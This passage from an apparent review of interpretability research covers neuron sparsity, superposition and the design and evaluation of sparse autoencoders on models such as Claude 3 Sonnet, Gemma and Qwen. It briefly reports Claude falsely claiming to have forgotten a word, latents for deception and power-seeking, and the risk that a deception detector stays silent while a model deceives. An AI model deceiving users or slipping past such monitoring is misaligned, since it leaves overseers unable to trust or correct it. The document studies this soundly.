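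This is a useful correction to the earlier work, which mostly judged neurons by what made them fire, but the inputs still matter. If "John" neurons fire in many unrelated situations, someone who wants to know why the model said "John" has to find out which one occurred.

### How many neurons a model needs

A neuron that is easy to interpret when it fires strongly may still be hard to interpret overall if the model depends on its many weak activations. To test this, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

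The result means that a description of the strong activations covers most of what matters for ordinary predictions. It is not evidence against superposition, although it is sometimes taken that way, because superposition works well precisely when activity is sparse. A neuron that responded to both French text and mentions of dogs, if both were rare, would also be silent most of the time and fire strongly when one of them appeared.

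Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the main alternative, the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and found that circuits built from MLP neurons were about as small as circuits built from those directions. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, a circuit should need many more of them to isolate one behaviour. The comparison depends on the quality of the autoencoders and on how small a circuit can be for the chosen tasks.

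The figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study found how many neurons must be kept so that the loss rises by no more than 2.9%.

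Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The same happened in all four dense families.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
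|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Two details also make the original result less impressive. First, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. If the shared expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, although inneratom-ai reduced this to 12% with a better rule for choosing which neurons to keep. Second, expert neurons look very selective, but they process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The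 study has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

The study's title claims more than its results show. A larger model may use more neurons because it represents more about each text, and each of them could still have a clear meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure. The rising neuron counts are more of a problem for understanding a whole model. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, so even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the descriptions would have to be summarised, probably by other AI systems.

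### Compressed stream, uncompressed neurons

The evidence so far suggests that the residual stream and the MLP neurons differ, and *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives reasons to expect this. Linsefors expects the stream of a typical language model to store extra features along almost perpendicular directions, but not the MLP neurons. The claim is limited to well-trained models at or near full capacity; superposition is unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity.

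One reason is that if a model used superposition everywhere, interference would build up until it spoiled the computation. The rough estimates for random directions put the interference from 100 active features in a 4,096-dimensional stream at about 0.16. Storing the same features in superposition across 16,384 neurons would add noise of only 0.08, because there are more neurons than dimensions. Independent errors add by their squares, so the total would rise only to about 0.17.

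A single layer would therefore lose little by using superposition in its neurons, but noise could build up over many layers. If each of 32 layers added independent noise of 0.08 to the same reading, and no layer removed any, the total would reach about 0.47, close to the detection threshold of 0.5. Noise is therefore a good argument against superposition in neurons only if errors accumulate. We don't know how fast they accumulate in a real model, since many features may pass through the stream without every layer writing to them.

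Errors would not accumulate if the model corrected them along the way, but Linsefors thinks such correction is probably not worth the resources it would use. This is the least certain of the reasons. A ReLU with a negative bias already removes small errors using almost no extra resources, though a feature that is present keeps its error. Whether a model would gain from more thorough correction depends on what else it could do with the same neurons, and finding that out requires measurements.

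Linsefors also argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is the most convincing reason, because it follows from the architecture. Every MLP block has its own neurons, but all the blocks share one stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they all write into 4,096 dimensions. The neurons may also need some compression, however. If a block needed to compute 50,000 features, its 14,336 neurons would be too few for each feature to have its own.

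A model can probably recall more facts than it has neurons, but this doesn't require tangling. The model can represent each fact by combining neurons with broader meanings, as in Olah's example of the red circle. Shone and Dunlap found something like this. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The last reason is that VPD, a method Linsefors cites, found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. VPD splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into separate pieces. If each piece does one job, there are enough neurons for every job to have its own. However, the number of pieces depends on how strongly the method is set to favour fewer pieces, and the count will be too low if the method merges two jobs into one piece. Even with enough neurons, each job may not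 sit on a single neuron. A piece could be spread over ten neurons that each also take part in other pieces, so a person inspecting one neuron would still find a mixture.

These reasons make Linsefors's conclusion plausible, mainly because of the shared stream. An estimate of how many features one MLP block computes would strengthen them.

### What clean neurons reveal about the stream

If most neurons do have one job, superposition in the residual stream could be more likely, even though this might seem to make superposition less likely in general. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction, so a neuron with one job gives us a direction whose meaning we know. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and its stream has 4,096 dimensions. If those neurons all had different meanings and later layers could read each one separately, the stream would hold far more features than dimensions, which is superposition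 by definition.

Shone and Dunlap offer some support for treating these directions as lasting features of the stream. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If every layer used its own code, a direction that means "John" in layer 28 would mean something else a few layers earlier.

Yet later layers cannot be reading all the neurons separately. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, and its stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each of these neurons wrote an independent feature of equal strength along a random direction, the interference would typically be √(286,000/5,376), about 7 times the signal, and no simple readout could recover a feature. Many neurons must therefore write along shared directions, cancel one another, or have only weak effects. The stream then holds fewer separate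 features than the number of neurons that write to it, but we cannot work out how many fewer from clean neurons alone.

Recording a model's neurons instead of its residual stream avoids the problem only for what the MLP blocks compute. Attention blocks also write to the stream, and they have no neurons. A list of active neurons also doesn't show what they mean in combination. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

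Goodfire, where Cammarata works, does not expect neurons to be enough either. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention.

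## Training a sparse dictionary on the stream

The usual tool for the residual stream is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a stream vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in the stream's space and a value at every token, with most values being zero. Training favors reconstructions that use few latents. It uses only stream vectors, without feature labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each latent responds to.

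### From a layer to a list of labels

An SAE is usually trained on a single layer, so the researcher first has to choose one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

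The researcher then runs text through the model and records the stream vector at each token. The amount of text varies widely: *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some of its SAEs on 50 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for GPT-4. A few extremely long vectors, mostly at the first token of a text, as with massive activations, can destabilise training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, leaves these vectors out. Vector lengths also differ greatly between layers, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) divides all the vectors from a layer by one constant in order to reuse the same training settings at every layer.

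The third decision is the size of the dictionary. Nobody knows how many features the stream holds, so the size is a guess limited by the computing budget. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 latents per stream dimension for most models and offers 64 for some.

During training, some latents stop activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. A dead latent normally gets no gradient, so it cannot recover by itself, and in their experiments up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by starting each latent's reading weights equal to its direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct. Latents that are still dead at the end of training can be discarded.

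The live latents still need labels. A common method is to give a language model some texts on which a latent is active and ask what they have in common. McDougall and colleagues then test the label by giving it to a model along with new texts and asking the model to predict which of them activate the latent. Someone looking for a latent that tracks a particular property can find it more quickly by comparing the latents' average values on texts with and without that property.

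### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let *x* be the stream vector and *z* the list of latent values. The encoder computes the values, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + … + *c*

Each row of the matrix *E* holds the reading weights of one latent, and *b* shifts its reading by a fixed amount. In the decoder, *d*₁ is the direction of latent 1, so the equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. The constant vector *c* represents what all tokens have in common, so the latents don't have to.

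Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *c* and all the directions to minimise the average of

|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*z*₁|*d*₁| + *z*₂|*d*₂| + *z*₃|*d*₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. It is not enough by itself, because with more latents than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rebuild a vector exactly. The second term, the L1 penalty, favours solutions with few active latents, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty multiplies each value by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every value and doubling the length of every direction.

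Whereas the toy networks of 2022 compressed a long list of known features into a short vector and then reconstructed the list, an SAE starts from the short vector and has to learn what the features are.

### Why the encoder needs its own weights and thresholds

The earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to each other in the plane shows what the encoder has to do. "French" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and "question" (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the dictionary already contains exactly these directions, and the encoder takes the dot product of its input with each one and applies a ReLU.

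A strongly French text might have the vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so the encoder returns (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. For a French text about a dog, whose vector is (0.5, 0.87), interference halves both readings, as we saw earlier. The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

Different reading weights can fix this. Suppose the encoder reads "French" with (1, 0.58) and "dog" with (0, 1.15), and the weights for "question" stay the same. The French weights are now perpendicular to the dog direction, and the dog weights to the French direction, so neither feature changes the other's reading. The French text about a dog now gives the correct result, (1, 1, 0), and each feature on its own is still read correctly.

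However, a French question has the vector (0.5, −0.87), and the new encoder turns it into (0, 0, 0.5), losing the French feature. No weights and biases would let this encoder correctly read every feature on its own and every pair. Training therefore has to favour the combinations that are common in its data, which it can do only if the reading weights are free to differ from the directions.

Thresholds also remove small false readings. Suppose a text has none of the three features, but other content in the stream adds the vector (0, 0.3). The dog reading becomes 0.26, and the ReLU keeps it because it is positive. A threshold of 0.3 sets every reading below 0.3 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This is better than a bias of −0.3, which would remove the false reading but also reduce the true French reading from 2 to 1.7. False readings are a much bigger problem in a large dictionary, where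 interference between random directions would push about half of the inactive latents above zero.

### Descent from sparse coding

Sparse dictionaries are much older than language models. In 1993, Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described signals as combinations of a few entries from an oversized dictionary. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to learn the dictionary from data. They trained it on small patches of natural photographs, and its entries resembled short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex.

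Neuroscientists use sparse coding to explain how neurons represent images, in models in which each dictionary entry stands for a biological neuron. Templeton and colleagues point out that interpretability reverses this. The network's activations are the data, and the dictionary entries are the hidden causes the researcher hopes to find.

Like basis pursuit, classical sparse coding searches for the best latent values separately for each input. An SAE instead computes them with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity.

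Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several of the classical methods and chose the weaker SAE for two reasons. It needs little enough compute to train on billions of examples, and a full search might recover features that the model itself cannot access, since a transformer layer, like an SAE, reads its input with a matrix and a simple nonlinearity. The second reason is sensible but rather speculative, and according to Shi and colleagues, later work that relied on it did not test it. If models pack features too densely to be read in one such step, as Vompa suggested, SAEs will miss those features.

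*Towards Monosemanticity* made the method popular, although it studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer rather than the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas the typical latent had a more specific meaning.

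Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models in which each neuron had a single meaning, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. That removed superposition, but neurons still had mixed meanings, because mixing two meanings lowers the loss even when no features overlap. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each with a different correct next word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model must guess among the other three words whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This persuaded Bricken and colleagues to separate the activations after training instead.

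In the same year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to the residual stream of small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both papers used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and together started the current wave of SAE research.

### Shrinkage, and ways to avoid it

The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents small, but because it grows with the size of every latent value, it also makes those values too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Take the French text with the vector (2, 0), and let λ be 1. Encoding it exactly as (2, 0, 0) gives a reconstruction error of 0 and a penalty of 2, for a total loss of 2. Encoding it as (1.5, 0, 0) gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75, so training pushes the value below the correct 2. In general, if one latent with a direction of length 1 should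 have the value *a*, the loss is lowest at *a* − λ/2.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searching for the activation values that best reconstructed the vectors. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were larger on average than the encoder's.

In the same experiment, repairing the values closed only part of the gap to newer SAEs trained without the penalty. The Gated SAE, an early remedy, uses separate paths to determine whether a latent is active and how large its value should be. Shi and colleagues report that most of its improvement comes from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. The L1 penalty evidently also worsens the directions the dictionary learns.

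**TopK** drops the penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder keeps the *k* largest readings at each token and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed GPT-2's stream better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grew with dictionary size.

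Its weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or the end of a complicated argument. Training also adapts the dictionary to one value of *k*, so the reconstruction gets worse if someone later keeps many more latents. Gao and colleagues prevented this by adding a second reconstruction loss with four times as many latents, which made reconstruction slightly less accurate at the original *k*.

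BatchTopK selects the largest readings across a whole batch of tokens. For example, with 1,000 tokens and an average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the 50,000 largest, so a complicated token can have more latents than a simple one. But during training, whether a latent is kept for a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, setting readings below it to zero and leaving readings above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a penalty on the number of active latents, known as L0. With λ equal to 1 again, the latent keeps its correct value of 2 on the French text, because dropping it would raise the squared error by 4 and lower the penalty by only 1.

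An L0 penalty is harder to train with, since moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing at any given token. It does change the average loss over many tokens, because some readings always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from readings in a narrow window around the threshold. If the latents in that window reduce the error by less than λ on average, training raises the threshold.

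On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the stream consistently better than Gated SAEs at a given sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. But randomly chosen latents from all three were about equally easy to interpret, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more meaningful latents. Compared with Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

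| Design | What limits the active latents | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | A penalty on their values | Simple to train | Shrinks the values |
| TopK | A fixed number per token | Exact control of sparsity | Simple and complicated tokens get the same number |
| BatchTopK | A fixed average per batch | The number can vary between tokens | Selection depends on the rest of the batch |
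| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | Keeps the values and lets the number vary | Needs an approximate gradient |

All except the first are in current use. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, *Gemma Scope 2* uses JumpReLU, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trains BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2. McDougall and colleagues also addressed two drawbacks of JumpReLU. To target a particular sparsity, they use a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen value. An additional penalty on latents that activate very often eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

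### Nested dictionaries and other targets

Every sparsity limit rewards merging features. If a text mentions a dog, an SAE could activate one latent for "animal" and another for "dog". If the dog latent also includes the animal direction, the SAE can activate that latent alone. The "animal" latent then does not activate on texts about dogs, so its label is misleading.

Matryoshka SAEs counter this by training nested dictionaries. The first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the vector alone, then the first 4,000, then the whole dictionary, and training minimizes the sum of the errors. Since the smallest dictionary has no room for a latent for every animal, it has to learn general latents that still work when more specific ones are available.

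Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma 2 2B, nested training reduced a standard measure of the problem, based on latents for the first letter of a word, from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. On models of board games, where researchers know the true features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs. The nesting also assumes that features form a hierarchy from general to specific, which is reasonable for animals, but we don't know how well it fits other features in the stream. Still, *Gemma Scope 2* uses nested training, and the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides nested BatchTopK dictionaries for every layer of three Gemma models.

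Another change is to train the SAE end to end, which means putting the rebuilt vector back into the model and comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones. Squared error gives the most weight to directions that vary a lot, even if they hardly affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents near one highly variable direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An end-to-end SAE that also had to reproduce later layers used two latents there.

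An SAE trained only to match the model's predictions may produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. Such SAEs also learned different latents when training started from different random weights. As a compromise, McDougall and colleagues train their SAEs on reconstruction first, then briefly fine-tune a few of them on a mixture of reconstruction and prediction matching.

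### More latents or more active latents

Dictionary size and the number of active latents affect the error differently. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their SAEs for GPT-4 that predicts the share of variance left unexplained. With 32 active latents, the predicted share is about 42% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents and 30% for one of 16 million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% unexplained. With 128 active latents, the predicted share for the 16-million-latent dictionary falls to 23%.

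Researchers were surprised to find that some reconstruction error remains no matter how large the dictionary is. This remaining error could come from noise in the stream or from structure that a short sum of directions cannot capture.

Lower reconstruction error does not always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with unlimited latents, one for every possible vector, would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent but explain nothing. Reconstruction also becomes trivial when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, and many latents are then active most of the time.

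Between these extremes, larger dictionaries generally scored better on the tests. More active latents made the SAE better at recovering known features such as sentiment, but simple word patterns then explained the latents less well, so no number of active latents is obviously correct. *Qwen-Scope* offers versions with 50 and 100 active latents, but these settings were chosen in advance and don't measure how many features are active in the model.

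### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that SAEs could work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been unclear until then. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. The stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several layers compute together can appear there as a single direction.

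*Scaling Monosemanticity* used a ReLU with an L1 penalty to train dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had roughly 12 million live latents.

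One latent responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some of its weaker activations are on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 of the latent's activations matched the Golden Gate Bridge label, and the strong ones were rated highly consistent with it. They found it harder to test whether the latent is active every time the bridge comes up.

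A latent can match a topic without having any influence on what the model writes. To test its influence, a researcher can steer the model by changing the latent's value during a run. If latent *i* has the value *z*ᵢ and the researcher wants it to be *v*, the stream vector becomes

*x* + (*v* − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

Setting *v* to zero removes the latent's contribution. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this method on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, and notes that it doesn't change the part of the stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

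When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to 10 times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the model's output as its label suggests, but weaker evidence about the latent's normal role, because the latent never reaches such a large value without intervention.

Another test is more informative because it changes a latent's activation in both directions. The latent is active on many kinds of programming mistake, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and lowering it made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

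Some of the latents are relevant to safety. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally claimed that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. They also found latents for deception and for seeking power, but they warn against reading much into this, since even a model that never lies needs to represent lying to understand a novel.

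To test whether the latents merely copied neurons, they compared a random sample of latents with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The latents were also considerably easier to interpret than MLP neurons in a separate comparison of 100 of each. Both tests relied on when neurons were active, so they would have missed neurons like the one for "John", whose inputs look unrelated but lead to the same output.

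The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latent. The chance passed 50% for concepts that appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live latents, or about 12 million for the largest dictionary. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live latents to have the same chance. The SAE may still represent a rare concept by combining several common ones, as "large city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

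Templeton and colleagues think they may have found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding all of them with the same method would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They have no direct measure of success, because a low loss is only a proxy for interpretability. The L1 penalty shrank the feature activations. An SAE at the middle layer can't capture features that later layers complete, and a full account of the model would also have to explain attention. They also consider it plausible that some features are multidimensional curved surfaces, which a dictionary of single directions would describe badly.

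### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Anthropic's dictionaries were trained on a private model, so most outside research relies on open collections. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most layers have dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model have residual stream dictionaries of up to a million. Each SAE also has a version fine-tuned on conversations, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* lacked. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP block instead of rebuilding a vector.

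*Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026 with SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. With two settings per layer, it has 544 SAEs in total, each with between 32,000 and 128,000 latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a Goodfire dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B that has 65,536 latents and covers only layer 19.

The Qwen team also used a dictionary to debug a Qwen3 model that had answered an English prompt with some Chinese mixed in. The team ranked the latents by how active they were during the answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. This is only one success, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

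These open dictionaries are all smaller than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and even that is small compared with what full coverage may require. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* reports OpenAI's estimate that a complete dictionary for GPT-4 might need billions or trillions of latents. Adding up existing dictionaries doesn't bring us much closer to that scale. The first Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, but Google DeepMind notes that many probably overlap, since neighbouring layers can represent the same feature.

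## Testing whether the recovered features are the model's own

A trained dictionary gives researchers thousands of directions with plausible labels. Showing that the model stores those features along those directions is harder, and showing that it uses them is harder still. A latent labelled "French" might activate reliably on French text even though the model uses a different part of the residual stream to choose the language of its next word. This matters when checking a model for deception, because a latent labelled "deception" may stay at zero while the model deceives.

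### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature into six levels, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The table shows these levels for the feature "is in French".

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The stream carries some information about whether a text is in French | Some reader of the stream beats a guess made without it |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of reader, such as a linear map, recovers the feature within a stated error | Measure that reader's error on new texts |
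| 3. Identification | The model stores the feature along this particular direction | Compare the direction with the true one |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can stand in for the stream vector | Put it into the model and compare the outputs |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Edit the feature, then measure the intended effect and the side effects |
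| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features explains the computation | Predict the results of new interventions before making them |

Evidence for a higher level does not always support the lower ones. Adding a direction halfway between "French" and "Paris" may make a model write French, which supports level 5, even if the model stores neither feature along that direction. Papers about SAEs mostly report tests of levels 2, 4 and 5. The claim that a dictionary contains the model's own features is level 3, which nobody can test directly in a language model because the true directions are unknown.

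### What the usual scores measure

The share of variance explained measures how closely a dictionary rebuilds the stream vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction implies correct directions. They made artificial vectors of 100 entries, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. Then they trained SAEs with the same number of latents as directions in the list, with 20 latents active on average. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 true directions matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

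These vectors are unusually crowded. The estimated interference, √(*k*/*m*), is 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A TopK SAE still recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the vectors did contain the information needed to find them. In a more realistic version where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

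A component's share of the variance is also an unreliable measure of its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues on a component that accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's vector. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of the vector's variance and still lose the component with the larger effect on the output.

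A more direct test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure the model's loss. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 11.0 when we set the stream vector to zero, and is 3.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 95% of the loss. If replacing the vector with its average instead of zero gives a loss of 5.0, the same SAE recovers only 80%. Published scores use both conventions, so they are not always comparable. Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide a large error in a rare behaviour.

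To score a latent's verbal label, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the label and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to guess which ones did. A high score shows that the latent follows a pattern people can describe, but such patterns are easy to find. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found one in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in the model's space, so the highest-scoring sentences along almost any direction have something in common.

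Editing latents can test whether a dictionary gives control over the model. RAVEL, a common editing benchmark, copies some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into the representation of "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy, so a good score shows that some combination of latents works, but not that any single latent matches a feature.

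*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Two of its scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, measure how removing selected latents affects probes. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary built from the true directions and exact values also scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal at its usual setting. Chanin advises against using either score.

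The audit's most reliable test trains a probe on a few latents to detect a known property. But on artificial data, such probes were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The tests are also poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures, including four of reconstruction, clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise.

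### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called splitting. The narrower latents may match real features of the model, but training can favour them even when they match none. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues, who scattered points around two centres in 100 dimensions. Only two features generated the data, but a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

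Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where one relevant property is which name came first. This two-valued property was split across at least ten latents, each active on a small, mostly separate group of prompts with no obvious theme, so someone who examined only one latent would miss most of the property.

Latents can also be too broad. Leask and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues report, trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in these directions, using about four of its 2,304 latents for each one. This suggests that many latents in the original dictionary combine several concepts, although the test covered only the directions, not how GPT-2 uses them.

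In absorption, the problem described earlier for "animal" and "dog", a specific latent activates in place of a general one. If the two latents have perpendicular directions of length 1, activating both gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favours the dictionary in which the general latent stays inactive.

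Shi and colleagues describe a latent from Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" carries the missing first-letter information. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score of the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the incorrect letters, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling, so absorption could be more or less common for other features.

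Hedging affects dictionaries that are too small. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for leashes, and a third of the texts about dogs mention a leash. If the latent has the value 1 on every text about a dog, the squared error is lowest when its direction is "dog" plus a third of "leash". The dictionary then adds some of the "leash" direction to its reconstruction of every text about a dog, even those that don't mention a leash. Allowing too few active latents has a similar effect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

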